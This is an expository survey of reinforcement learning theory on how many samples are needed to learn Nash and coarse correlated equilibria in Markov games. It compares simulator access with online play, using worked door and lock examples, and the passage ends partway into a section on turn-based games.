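# Sample Complexity of Learning Equilibria in Markov Games: Generative Model versus Interaction

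## Markov games, equilibria and the two ways of getting data

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several players acting in an environment that changes in response to what they do. At each step, all players choose their actions at the same time, each receives a reward, and the environment moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and everyone's actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as the stochastic game, a name game theorists still use. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error), and one with a single state is an ordinary one-shot game such as rock-paper-scissors. Much of the theory of training several agents together, whether for poker, driving or teams of robots, starts from Markov games.

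In a Markov game, each player's best strategy depends on how the others play, so there is usually no single best way to play. The goal is instead an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players know the transition probabilities, finding an equilibrium is a computational problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this the planning problem and distinguishes it from the learning problem, in which the players do not know the probabilities and have to work from samples.

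A learner can get samples in two ways. With a simulator, it can request an outcome for any situation, including those that rarely come up in play. Without one, it has to play the game from the beginning repeatedly and reach the informative situations through its own moves. The known guarantees for these two learners have often differed. Since about 2020, theorists have studied how large the difference is and whether it exists because exploration requires more samples or only because the proofs are weak.

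### The model, and two players at a door

Most of the results concern games in which every episode lasts a fixed number of steps. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a finite-horizon game by four ingredients:

- S states, and H steps in each episode.
- m players, of whom player i has A_i actions. A joint action **a** is one action for each player, so there are A_1 × ... × A_m joint actions.
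- Transition probabilities P_h(s′ | s, **a**): the chance of moving to state s′ when the players take joint action **a** in state s at step h. These may differ from one step to the next.
- Rewards r_{i,h}(s, **a**) between 0 and 1: what player i receives for that joint action in that state at that step.

In a small example, two players stand in a hall in front of a closed door. Behind the door is a vault with two sacks, one large and one small. The hall and the vault are the two states, so S = 2. Each episode starts in the hall and lasts two steps, so H = 2. In the hall, each player either waits, for an immediate reward of 0.2, or pushes, for no immediate reward. If both push at step 1, the door opens with probability 1/2 and the players spend step 2 in the vault. Otherwise they spend step 2 in the hall. In the vault, each player reaches for one sack. If they choose different sacks, the player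 who chose the large one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.5. If they choose the same sack, both get 0.

Each player has two actions, so there are four joint actions, and a full description of the game has S × H × 4 = 16 entries. The only transition probability that matters is the chance that the door opens when both players push. A learner with no prior knowledge of the game has to find it.

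### Policies, values and the gap

A Markov policy for one player assigns probabilities to that player's actions based only on the current state and step. A joint policy does the same for joint actions, so the players can coordinate, for example by acting on the same coin flip. If the players randomise independently, the joint policy is a product policy.

The value of a joint policy π to player i is the total reward the player can expect from some step to the end:

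V_{i,h}^π(s) = E[ r_{i,h} + r_{i,h+1} + ... + r_{i,H} | the state at step h is s ].

Since each reward is at most 1, values at the first step lie between 0 and H. They are computed backward from the last step. Suppose both players push, then each toss their own coin to choose a sack if the door opens, or wait if it stays shut. In the vault, each player gets the large sack with probability ¼ and the small one with probability ¼, so the second step is worth 0.375. In the hall, the second step is worth 0.2. The value at step 1 is therefore 0 + ½ × 0.375 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2875 for each player.

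To find out whether one player could do better, we hold the other player's policy fixed. The remaining player then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the same backward calculation gives a best response. Against a partner who pushes and then picks a sack at random, waiting twice earns 0.4, while pushing and then always reaching for the large sack earns ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35. The best response is therefore to wait, which gains 0.4 − 0.2875 = 0.1125.

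The equilibrium gap of a policy is the largest gain of this kind that any player can make:

gap(π) = max over players i and start states s of [ V_{i,1}^{⋆,π₋ᵢ}(s) − V_{i,1}^π(s) ].

Here π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all players except i, and the star marks the best response to them. A player who deviates randomises independently of the others and can't use any shared randomness.

Papers differ slightly on this definition. Chen and colleagues take the worst case over all start states, as does *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022). *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) fixes one start state, as the door game does. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also fixes the start state, but it adds the two players' gains where the others take the larger one. Adding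 changes the number by a factor of two at most, which does not affect any rate in this literature. The choice of start states matters more, because a guarantee from every state also covers states where no real episode begins.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy with a gap of zero, meaning that the players act independently and none of them can gain by deviating alone. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a product policy whose gap is at most ε. The push-and-toss policy above is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε ≥ 0.1125. Waiting at both steps gives each player 0.4 and is an exact Nash equilibrium, because a player who pushes alone gives up 0.2 and the door stays shut.

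The players never open the door in any Nash equilibrium of this game. If they did, they would also have to play a Nash equilibrium inside the vault, and there are only three. In two of them, one player takes the large sack and the other takes the small one. In the third, each player reaches for the large sack with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 1/3. In all three, at least one player expects at most 0.5 from the vault. That player waits, because pushing is worth at most 0.35 and waiting is worth 0.4.

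Suppose the players share a coin flip. Player 1 takes the large sack on heads, and player 2 takes it on tails. The vault is then worth 0.75 to each player, and pushing is worth ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.475. A player who deviates, and so ignores the coin, gets at most 0.4, so neither player gains by deviating. The players also do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint policy, possibly coordinated, from which no player gains by switching to an independent policy of their own. An ε-CCE allows a gain of up to ε. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, and the set of CCEs is usually much larger. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simple game in which both players earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Only three pairs of action probabilities belong to Nash equilibria,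 while the pairs that a CCE can produce fill a quadrilateral.

The correlated equilibrium (CE) lies between the Nash equilibrium and the CCE. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each player their part. In a CCE, no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. A CE also requires that no player gains by deviating after hearing their recommendation. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, suppose the mediator picks one symbol at random and recommends it to both players. They always tie and earn ½. A player who commits to rock beforehand also averages ½, because the opponent's symbol is random, and the same holds for paper and scissors, so this is a CCE. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent heard it too and can win by playing paper, so it is far from a CE. The CCE is therefore a weak prediction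 of behaviour, because it is stable only among players who cannot act on their recommendations.

### Why the theory has two targets

In papers on learning in Markov games, the goal is almost always a Nash equilibrium for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and a CCE for other games. The main reason for this choice is computational.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' marginal policies under any CCE form a Nash equilibrium. Let v be player 1's expected return under the CCE. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, so no policy earns more than v against player 2's marginal policy. Player 2 cannot gain either, so no policy for player 2 holds player 1 below v when player 1 follows their marginal policy. If both players follow their marginal policies independently, player 1 therefore earns exactly v and neither player can improve. The same argument shows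 that the marginal policies of an ε-CCE form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, both marginal policies are uniform over the three symbols, which is the game's familiar solution. In zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium also guarantees player 1 at least v whatever player 2 does, which need not hold in general-sum games.

Outside this case, Nash equilibria are hard to compute even when every probability is known. Computing one in a two-player game with general payoffs is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have solutions, by a fixed-point or parity argument, but *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) notes that no efficient algorithm for them is known. Approximate equilibria are also hard to compute. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation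 Games* (2025) describes how hardness was proved first for an approximation error ε that shrinks exponentially with the number of actions, then for one that shrinks polynomially, and then for a constant ε. These results also apply to Markov games, because a one-shot game is a Markov game with one state. With more than two players, the problem can be hard even in zero-sum games. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that computing approximate Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete even when two players face two others.

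A CCE is much easier to compute. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that linear programming finds one in a one-shot game, and that backward induction extends this to a finite-horizon game. This method solves the last step at every state, uses the resulting values as payoffs for the step before, and continues to step 1. In the door game, the shared coin makes the vault worth 0.75 to each player. Step 1 is then a 2×2 game in which each player earns 0.475 if both push and 0.4 if both wait. If only one pushes, that player earns 0.2 and the other earns 0.4. Both pushing is an equilibrium of this game.

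The easy result depends on letting the policy vary with the step. In games without a last step, a stationary policy, which applies the same rule whenever a state recurs, is desirable. However, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that even a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard to compute for two players. Farina and colleagues extend this hardness result to games in which only one player influences the transitions.

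All of this concerns computing time, not data. Chen and colleagues give a sample bound that covers Nash equilibria in games with any number of players, assuming that some planning routine can solve the estimated game at the end. The obstacle to finding Nash equilibria in general games is therefore solving the estimated game, not collecting enough data.

### The two protocols

In both standard settings, the learner controls all the players during training, which is called self-play. The settings differ in what the learner can choose and what it observes.

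**Generative model**, also called a simulator. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh studied it for single agents in 1999.

- *The learner chooses* any state s, any joint action **a** and any step h, in any order and as often as it likes. Each choice may depend on earlier answers.
- *The learner observes* one next state, drawn from P_h(· | s, **a**) independently of all previous draws, along with the players' rewards for that entry if it does not already know them.

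**Online interaction.**

- *The learner chooses* a policy for every player before each episode, on the basis of the episodes so far. It does not choose the start state, which is fixed or comes from a fixed distribution.
- *The learner observes* one run of the game: the state at each of the H steps, the actions, the rewards and the state that follows. It cannot jump to another state or go back a step, and the next episode begins at the start again.

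Some online algorithms need less information than this. In the one Jin and colleagues propose, each player sees only the states and their own actions and rewards. In a third setting, offline learning, the learner receives a fixed log of past play and cannot collect more data.

In the door game, a learner with a generative model can request the entry "hall, step 1, both push" as many times as it wants. A learner that plays the game also starts in the hall, so it can test the door just as easily. But it reaches the vault only if both players push and they get lucky, and in larger games a state may lie behind many such doors.

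The rewards in the example matter as much as the door, but most of the theory treats rewards as known. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) give the usual reason in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, which is that estimating rewards takes so few samples compared with estimating transitions that it affects only lower-order terms. They add that in games, unlike in single-agent problems, it can matter whether the learner knows the rewards *while* it is sampling.

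### Counting samples

A learner must output a policy whose equilibrium gap is at most the accuracy ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows a failure probability δ because an unlucky run of samples can mislead any method. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the smallest number of samples with which it meets this requirement on every game of a given size. A minimax lower bound is a number of samples below which every algorithm fails to meet it on some game of that size. When the best algorithm's sample complexity matches the lower bound, the minimum number of samples needed is known.

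The door example shows how the number of trials depends on ε and δ. Pushing with the shared coin is worthwhile only if the door opens with probability above 4/11, so the learner needs to estimate that probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials are enough to estimate it to within ε, with failure probability at most δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, that makes 738 trials. Halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the number, to about 2,950. Cutting δ fiftyfold instead, to 0.1%, only doubles it, to about 1,520. This is why nearly every rate in the field contains 1/ε², while δ appears only inside a logarithm.

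Theorists usually leave out such logarithms. The notation O(·) drops constant factors, and Õ(·) drops logarithmic factors as well. The dropped factors can be large. The main theorems of Li and colleagues contain the fourth power of a logarithm, which is about 36,000 when the quantity inside the logarithm is a million. Rates in Õ show how the need for data grows with the size of the game, but they are poor guides to how much data a particular game will take.

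Results for online play are often stated as regret, the sum over all K episodes of how far each of the learner's policies fell short. In the two-player setting of Liu and colleagues, regret is the sum of the equilibrium gaps of the K policies. To get a single policy, one picks an episode at random and keeps its policy, whose expected gap is the regret divided by K. A regret of √(CK) thus gives an expected gap of √(C/K), which falls to ε after about C/ε² episodes. For a single agent with S states and A actions, Chen and colleagues convert a regret of order √(SAH³K) into SAH³/ε² episodes in this way.

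Episodes, though, are not samples. A sample is one observed transition and an episode contains H of them, so

H³SA/ε² episodes = H × H³SA/ε² samples = H⁴SA/ε² samples.

Papers use both units, often under the same name. Liu and colleagues use "sample complexity" to mean a number of episodes, while Li and colleagues use it to mean a number of samples, though they give both units when comparing earlier work. Secondary accounts convert between the two without saying so. Liu and colleagues state their bound for games with many players as H⁴S² ∏A_i/ε², where ∏A_i is the number of joint actions. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same result with H⁵ in place of H⁴. Both are correct, because the first counts episodes and the second counts samples, with H samples per episode. The table shows essentially the same lower bound as stated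 in four papers.

| Work | Game | Unit | Lower bound as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | two-player, finite horizon | episodes | H³S(A₁ + A₂)/ε² |
| Jin and colleagues | many players, finite horizon | episodes | H³S · max A_i/ε² |
| Li and colleagues | many players, finite horizon | samples | H⁴S · max A_i/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | two-player, discounted | samples | S(A₁ + A₂)/((1−γ)³ε²) |

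(For two players the sum and the maximum of the action counts differ by a factor of two at most.)

The last row is for discounted games, which never end. A reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as a reward now, for some discount factor γ below 1. Values are therefore at most 1/(1−γ), which plays the role of H, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100. The bound grows as the cube of this horizon, while the finite-horizon bound in samples grows as the fourth power of H. The extra H arises because transition probabilities in a finite-horizon game may change at every step, so the learner has to estimate H separate tables instead of one. The number of samples per table entry grows as the cube of the horizon in both cases.

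Li and colleagues write H for the horizon in both discounted and finite-horizon games. Their introduction gives Zhang and colleagues' simulator result as H³SA₁A₂/ε² samples, just before Liu and colleagues' online result of H⁴SA₁A₂/ε². The factor of H between the two comes entirely from comparing a discounted game with a finite-horizon one, not from having a simulator.

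## What an oracle supplies that play does not

A learner with an oracle can do anything that a learner who plays can do. To simulate an episode, it queries the oracle at the start state and step 1, using a joint action picked by the policy it is trying. It then picks the next joint action at the returned state, queries again at step 2, and continues to step H. The H answers have the same distribution as a real episode, which also uses H samples. A random start state needs only one more call, because a game with a random start is equivalent to one with a dummy start state that leads to the real ones with the right probabilities (Cui and Du, 2022, *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*).

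Any algorithm that learns from play also runs on an oracle with the same guarantee, so oracle access never needs more samples than play for the same goal. A lower bound on the number of oracle samples therefore also applies to play. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) maps which kinds of access can simulate which others. Such comparisons need to count samples in the same unit, but the paper counts single transitions for an oracle and episodes for play. The difference doesn't matter when the question is whether a problem is learnable at all, but it can matter in Markov games, where the known rates for the two protocols sometimes differ only by powers of H.

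Play cannot imitate an oracle in return. It falls short in four ways, and they cost very different amounts.

### Reaching every state

Suppose two players face a lock that takes ten steps to open. At each step, each player presses one of two buttons, and only one of the four joint actions keeps the lock live. The other three jam it for the rest of the episode. If the lock is still live after all ten steps, each player earns 1. Otherwise they earn nothing. The game has two states, live and jammed, and the players can see which one they are in.

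Players who press buttons at random pass each step with probability 1/4 and all ten with probability 1/4¹⁰, or one in 1,048,576. On average they need about a million episodes, or ten million samples, to open the lock once. With twenty steps they would need about a trillion episodes.

A learner with an oracle can query step 7 of a live lock without getting through the first six steps. Three queries per step are enough, because if three joint actions jam the lock, the fourth must be right. The learner therefore finds the whole combination with at most 30 samples.

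The learner that plays needed a million episodes because it explored at random. It can do far better if it remembers what it has tried. In each episode it repeats the joint actions it knows are right, then tries an untested one at the first step it has not solved. If the lock jams, it has ruled out one wrong joint action. If not, it guesses at the next step. The game has only 30 wrong joint actions, so the learner knows the combination after at most 30 episodes, or 300 samples. That is ten times as many samples as the oracle learner needs, because every test takes a full episode of ten steps.

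In games with random transitions, some states are hard to reach whatever the players do. Directed exploration still needs only polynomially many episodes, because the learner can ignore very rare states and reach the others often enough. If p is the highest probability with which any joint policy reaches a state at a given step, mistakes there reduce a player's expected reward by at most pH, since at most H in reward can follow. There are SH state-step pairs, so ignoring all those with p below ε/(2SH²) reduces it by at most ε/2 in total. For each remaining pair, some joint policy gets there with probability at least ε/(2SH²), so n visits take about 2SH²n/ε episodes or fewer. As with the lock, the learner can find these policies step by step, because once it knows the transitions up to step h, it can work out how best to reach any state at step h + 1.

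This argument is crude, and most algorithms do not go through the states one at a time. They use optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the policy that looks best also leads to them. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, list five algorithms for two-player zero-sum games that explore from a fixed start state, and each needs a number of episodes polynomial in S, H, 1/ε and the action counts. Most earlier finite-sample results for such games avoided the need to explore by assuming a simulator, or by assuming that one player could reach every state whatever the other did.

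Polynomial bounds can still be large. Optimistic Nash Q-learning, one of the algorithms in the list, needs on the order of H⁵SA₁A₂/ε² episodes. For a zero-sum game the size of the lock and ε = 0.5, that is 3.2 million episodes before constants and logarithms, more than random play needs to open the lock. With twenty steps, the formula gives about 100 million episodes, while random play needs about a trillion. These guarantees must hold for every game of a given size, so they are far larger than the number of episodes a learner needs if it knows it is facing a lock.

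### Learning from the last step backward

The learner computes values backward from the last step, and an oracle lets it collect its data in the same order. Li and colleagues' algorithm Q-FTRL does this, finishing all sampling and learning for step h + 1 before drawing any samples at step h. By then the estimated value of each next state is fixed, so every sample at step h measures the same quantity, the reward plus that value.

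Play produces data in the opposite order. In the door game from the previous section, two new learners may both reach for the large sack whenever the door opens. The vault is then worth nothing to them, so pushing is worth only ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, while waiting is worth 0.4. Once they learn to share the sacks with a coin flip, pushing is worth 0.475. But they can practise in the vault only if they push and the door opens, and early on pushing looks worse than waiting. An oracle learner would learn how to play in the vault before deciding whether to push.

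An online learner can deal with changing values in several ways:

- **It can store counts of transitions.** The transition probabilities stay the same while the values change, so the learner can recompute all values from the last step after each episode. This means keeping an entry for every joint action.
- **It can let old updates fade.** In the algorithms of Bai and colleagues, the t-th visit to an entry gets weight (H + 1)/(H + t), where an ordinary average would give it 1/t. For H = 10 and many visits, the latest tenth of the visits ends up with about two-thirds of the total weight, and the first half with about 1/2,000. The estimate follows the changing values, but it uses only a small part of the data.
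- **It can play in blocks**, with the first block for step H, the next for step H − 1 and so on. This copies the oracle's order, but in a ten-step game only one transition in ten would come from the step the learner is working on. It would also need to know how to reach the late states before it had learned anything. Li and colleagues note that online play cannot follow their schedule without losing information.

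Even with an oracle, the players learn at the same time, so at step h each faces opponents whose policies change from one round to the next. This difficulty arises under both protocols and has no counterpart in single-agent problems.

Chen and colleagues point out that in online learning each sample depends on the learner's earlier decisions, while the oracle samples in their single-agent analysis are statistically independent, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Some of the difference between the published bounds for the two protocols could therefore come from the analysis rather than from a real need for more data.

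### Guarantees from every state

Play cannot always provide the data needed for a guarantee that covers every start state rather than only a fixed one.

In the door game, every episode begins in the hall, so play never yields a sample of the vault at step 1. Samples of the vault at step 2 do not help, since the probabilities and rewards may differ between steps. An oracle learner can query the vault at step 1 directly.

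A learner that relies on play may also reach a state too rarely to learn much about it. Suppose that the door opens only once in 10,000 pushes, and that the learner needs 738 samples from the vault, the previous section's figure for estimating a probability to within 0.05. It would need about 7.4 million episodes, while a learner with an oracle would need only 738 calls. If play starts in the hall, however, even the worst mistake in the vault lowers a player's expected payoff by at most 1 × 1/10,000. The vault's rarity therefore makes a guarantee from the hall easy, but a guarantee from inside the vault requires many episodes.

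An oracle can imitate play, but a play algorithm run on an oracle still guarantees a small gap only from the start state. To cover every state, the learner could run it once from each of the S possible starts, but this would take S times as many samples, and the players would have to remember where they began. An oracle result is therefore stronger than a play result with the same rate.

Seeking an equilibrium only from a fixed start state does not reduce the known lower bound on sample complexity. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound for this weaker goal, and it matches the one Li and colleagues prove for all states. In the hardest games, an algorithm has to learn about nearly the whole game even when the goal concerns only the start state.

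### Testing one player's actions against the same opponents

Finding a best response means comparing one player's actions while the others keep to their policies. With an oracle, the learner can easily do this by choosing a state, fixing player 1's action, drawing the other players' actions from their current policies, and sampling the outcome, then repeating this for player 1's other actions. In each round, Li and colleagues draw one such sample for every state and every action of that player.

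A learner that plays can also tell player 1 to try a particular action while the others follow their policies, but it sees the outcome of only one action before the game moves on. Comparing ten actions takes ten visits to the same state, and if the players update their policies between visits, the tenth action is tested against different policies than the first. The learner could freeze everyone's policy until it has tried all ten, but then it needs ten visits for each update.

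In the vault, for instance, a player whose partner picks a sack at random earns 0.5 on average from the large sack and 0.25 from the small one. An oracle learner can try both with two calls, but a learner that plays has to get the door open twice, which takes four episodes on average even if both players always push.

### What it takes to check an equilibrium

Work on offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed log of past play, shows most clearly which data are needed to learn an equilibrium. The log covers a policy if it contains every combination of step, state and joint action that can arise under the policy. The degree of coverage is the ratio of how often a combination comes up under the policy to how often it comes up in the log. If the players in the log both push one time in ten, and the policy always has them both push, the ratio is 10, and the guarantees require about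 ten times as much data as a log of the policy itself would. If they never both push in the log, the ratio is infinite.

With one agent, the log only needs to cover an optimal policy. Cui and Du prove that this condition is not enough in two-player zero-sum games, using two one-shot games that differ in a single payoff. Player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂ to maximize the payoff, and player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂ to minimize it.

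| Joint action | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| a₁, b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| a₂, b₁ | 0 | 1 | no |
| a₂, b₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |

In game 1 the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). Player 1 stays with a₁ because switching to a₂ would cut the payoff to 0. In game 2 the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), and player 2 stays with b₂ because switching to b₁ would raise the payoff to 1. The log contains both of these action pairs but not (a₂, b₁), the entry that determines which one is the equilibrium. However long the log is, and whatever policies the learner returns, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games.

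Cui and Du conclude that the data must cover every pair of policies in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays any policy. They call this condition unilateral concentration, though later papers often call it unilateral coverage. They show that a learner can fail if the data misses even one of these pairs. If the data covers them all, their algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium from about C\*SA₁A₂H³/ε² logged episodes, where C\* is the worst coverage ratio among the pairs.

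In a one-shot game, the data must cover a cross of entries, the row and the column through the equilibrium. With ten actions each, that is 19 entries out of 100, but the bound still contains the full product A₁A₂. Cui and Du left open whether this product is necessary, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) set out to remove it. The coverage condition is necessary only in the worst case. According to *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023), data on only some of the deviations can be enough in particular games.

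In a game with several steps, a deviation can also lead to states that the equilibrium never visits, and the learner needs data on the ones that a single player can reach alone. Suppose both players press the wrong button at every step of the lock. This earns them nothing, but it is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can keep the lock live alone. To check it, the learner needs data on the players' joint action and the two single-player deviations at each of the ten steps. These are 30 of the game's 80 entries, and after step 1 none of them involves a live lock. A learner that only has to find one equilibrium, whichever it is, can stop there without opening the lock.

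Now suppose that only player 1's buttons count. Player 1 can then open the lock alone, so for any ε below 1, no policy that leaves it shut is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and the learner has to find the combination. More generally, an online learner has to visit the states that matter for such deviations without knowing in advance where the equilibrium is. An oracle learner does not know that either, but it can sample any deviation without first reaching the relevant state through play.

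### Returning to states already seen

Local access lies between play and an oracle. The learner can return to any state it has visited and try any joint action there. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it as episodic play in which the learner may also start an episode from any state it has already visited, at the step where it visited it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation*, use the same idea for games. A learner with an oracle can simulate local access, and a learner with local access can start every episode from the beginning, as in play. For the same goal, local access therefore needs at most as many samples as play and at least as many as an oracle.

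With local access, a learner solves the ten-step lock with at most 39 samples. It tries joint actions at step 1, going back after each failure, until one keeps the lock live, then does the same at each later step. If three actions fail at any of the first nine steps, the learner still has to sample the fourth, because it can return to the next state only after entering it. An oracle needs at most 30 samples, and directed play at most 300.

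Local access saves much more when a state is hard to reach by chance. If the door opens once in 10,000 pushes, a learner needs about 10,000 episodes to enter the vault for the first time, but it can then return there for the other 737 samples. Local access also lets the learner hold one player's action fixed and resample the others' actions, but only in states it has already reached through play. It cannot sample a state that play never reaches, such as the vault at step 1.

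Local access is also easier to provide than a full oracle. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, point out that in a large problem the learner may not know which states exist. To query an oracle for a robot arm, it would need to know which positions and velocities are physically possible, and for a video game, which images are real frames. States the learner has already seen are certainly possible, and most simulators can save and reload them. In their experiments, many agents that earned no reward on a hard exploration task called Deep Sea solved it easily once they could return to earlier states.

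The learner still has to decide which states to return to. Mhammedi and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because finding the informative states already requires exploration. In Yin and colleagues' method, the learner returns to the states whose values it is least sure of.

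## Uniform sampling with a generative model

A learner with a generative model can sample any pair of state and joint action, and the simplest strategy is to sample every pair equally often. The plug-in method does this, estimates the game from the samples, and then solves the estimated game as if it were the real one.

### The plug-in method

The method has three steps:

1. For every state s, step h and joint action **a**, the learner draws N next states from the oracle.
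2. It estimates each transition probability as a frequency, P̂_h(s′ | s, **a**) = (number of the N samples that landed in s′) / N. Together with the known rewards, these frequencies define an estimated game.
3. It computes an equilibrium of the estimated game and returns it.

If the door from the earlier example opens in 389 of 738 trials, the learner solves a game in which it opens with probability 0.527. In that game, pushing with the shared coin is worth 0.49 and waiting is worth 0.4, so the learner returns the push-and-coin policy. That policy is also a CCE of the real game, where the door opens half the time.

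The third step requires computation but no further samples. For two-player zero-sum games, the usual method is Nash value iteration, which runs backward induction on the estimated probabilities and solves a one-shot zero-sum game at each state. For other games, the backward induction computes a CCE at each state instead, either by linear programming or by simulating players who learn from repeated play.

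The learner fixes all its queries in advance, so nothing it observes changes what it samples next.

### How many samples each entry needs

Let π be an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no player can gain by deviating from it there. In the real game, a player can then gain at most the error in the estimated value of π plus the error in the estimated value of the best response to it. If each error is at most ε/2, π is an ε-equilibrium of the real game. This argument holds for both Nash equilibria and CCEs, including in general-sum games, where different equilibria can have different values.

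N therefore has to be large enough to make these value estimates accurate. Values lie between 0 and H, so by Hoeffding's inequality an average of N sampled values is off by about H/√N. If that error occurs at each of the H steps, the total error is about H²/√N. By this crude calculation, keeping the total below ε requires N of order H⁴/ε².

This is too pessimistic, because a player's expected remaining reward cannot vary by H at every step. The variance of the total reward in an episode is the sum of the variances contributed by each step. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so these variances add up to at most H². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the H standard deviations then add up to at most H√H. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the error of an average, then gives a total error of about H√H/√N, so N of order H³/ε² is enough for an error of ε.

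Suppose, for example, that an episode has 100 steps and that at each step there is a 1% chance that all rewards stop. A player has at most 100 left to earn, so the standard deviation at one step is at most about 10. The standard deviations over 100 steps therefore add up to at most about 1,000, compared with 10,000 in the crude calculation. Since N grows with the square of the error, the refined argument reduces the number of samples required by a factor of 100.

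A second difficulty is that the values in the estimated game depend on the same samples whose errors the proof has to bound, while the standard inequalities assume values chosen independently of the samples. A crude remedy is to require accuracy for every possible assignment of values to the S states at once, using a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all cases. There are so many assignments that this multiplies N by about S.

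Finite-horizon games avoid this problem because, with backward induction, the values at step h + 1 depend only on samples from later steps, which are independent of the samples at step h. Discounted games use the same transition table at every step, so this independence is lost, and Zhang and colleagues adapt a technique from single-agent theory. For a given state s, they alter the game so that play never leaves s once it arrives, and they fix the value of s at u. The values of the altered game then do not depend on any sample taken at s. If u equals the value of s in the estimated game, the altered and estimated games have the same values at every state. This u is not known in advance, so they cover its range with a grid of 2/(1−γ)² candidates, which is 20,000 for γ = 0.99. A union bound over the grid adds only a logarithm to the bound.

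### The total

Chen and colleagues state the finite-horizon result for any number of players. For every ε up to √H, the plug-in method returns an ε-Nash equilibrium or an ε-CCE with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ C · (H³/ε²) · log(S·H·N·A_1⋯A_m/δ)

for some constant C. The game has S × H × A_1⋯A_m entries, so the total is of order

H⁴ S A_1 A_2 ⋯ A_m / ε² samples.

For the door game with ε = 0.1, this is 800 samples for each of 16 entries, or 12,800 in all, before constants and logarithms. Half of them go to step 2, where the next state doesn't matter because the episode ends there. Another quarter go to the vault at step 1, although no episode starts there.

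The theorem applies only when ε ≤ √H, so it does not cover coarser accuracies. With H = 100, it covers gaps up to 10, while values can reach 100. Even at a gap of 10, it requires about 10,000 samples per entry and gives no guarantee with fewer. In contrast, Li and colleagues note that the plug-in method is optimal at every accuracy for a single agent.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier proved the discounted counterpart for two-player zero-sum games. If the players have A and B actions, the method needs about SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, for ε up to 1/√(1−γ). This is enough to estimate the value of the game with any accurate planning routine. Finding good policies is harder. The obvious way is to play the equilibrium of the estimated values in each state, but the small losses at each step accumulate over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ). This raises the bound to SAB/((1−γ)⁵ε²), which is 10,000 times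 as many samples when γ = 0.99.

Using a smooth planning routine, one whose policies change only slightly when the values change slightly, recovers the cubic rate. An ordinary solver may not be smooth, because a player who is nearly indifferent between two actions can switch after a tiny change in payoffs. Adding a small bonus for randomising makes the solution unique and stable, and the sample count depends only logarithmically on the degree of smoothness.

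Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, extend the approach to discounted games with general payoffs. They scale values by 1 − γ and need about 1/((1−γ)α²) samples per entry for accuracy α, which is the same 1/((1−γ)³ε²) in unscaled values. Their version based on Hoeffding's inequality alone needs 1/(1−γ)³ times as many samples, which is a million times as many when γ = 0.99.

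### When players take turns

The product of action counts arises because the players move simultaneously. In a turn-based game such as backgammon, one player controls each state, so an entry consists of a state and one player's action. If each player has 10 actions, a state has 10 entries instead of the 100 in a simultaneous game. The opponent replies at the next state, so the reply affects the current choice only through that state's value.

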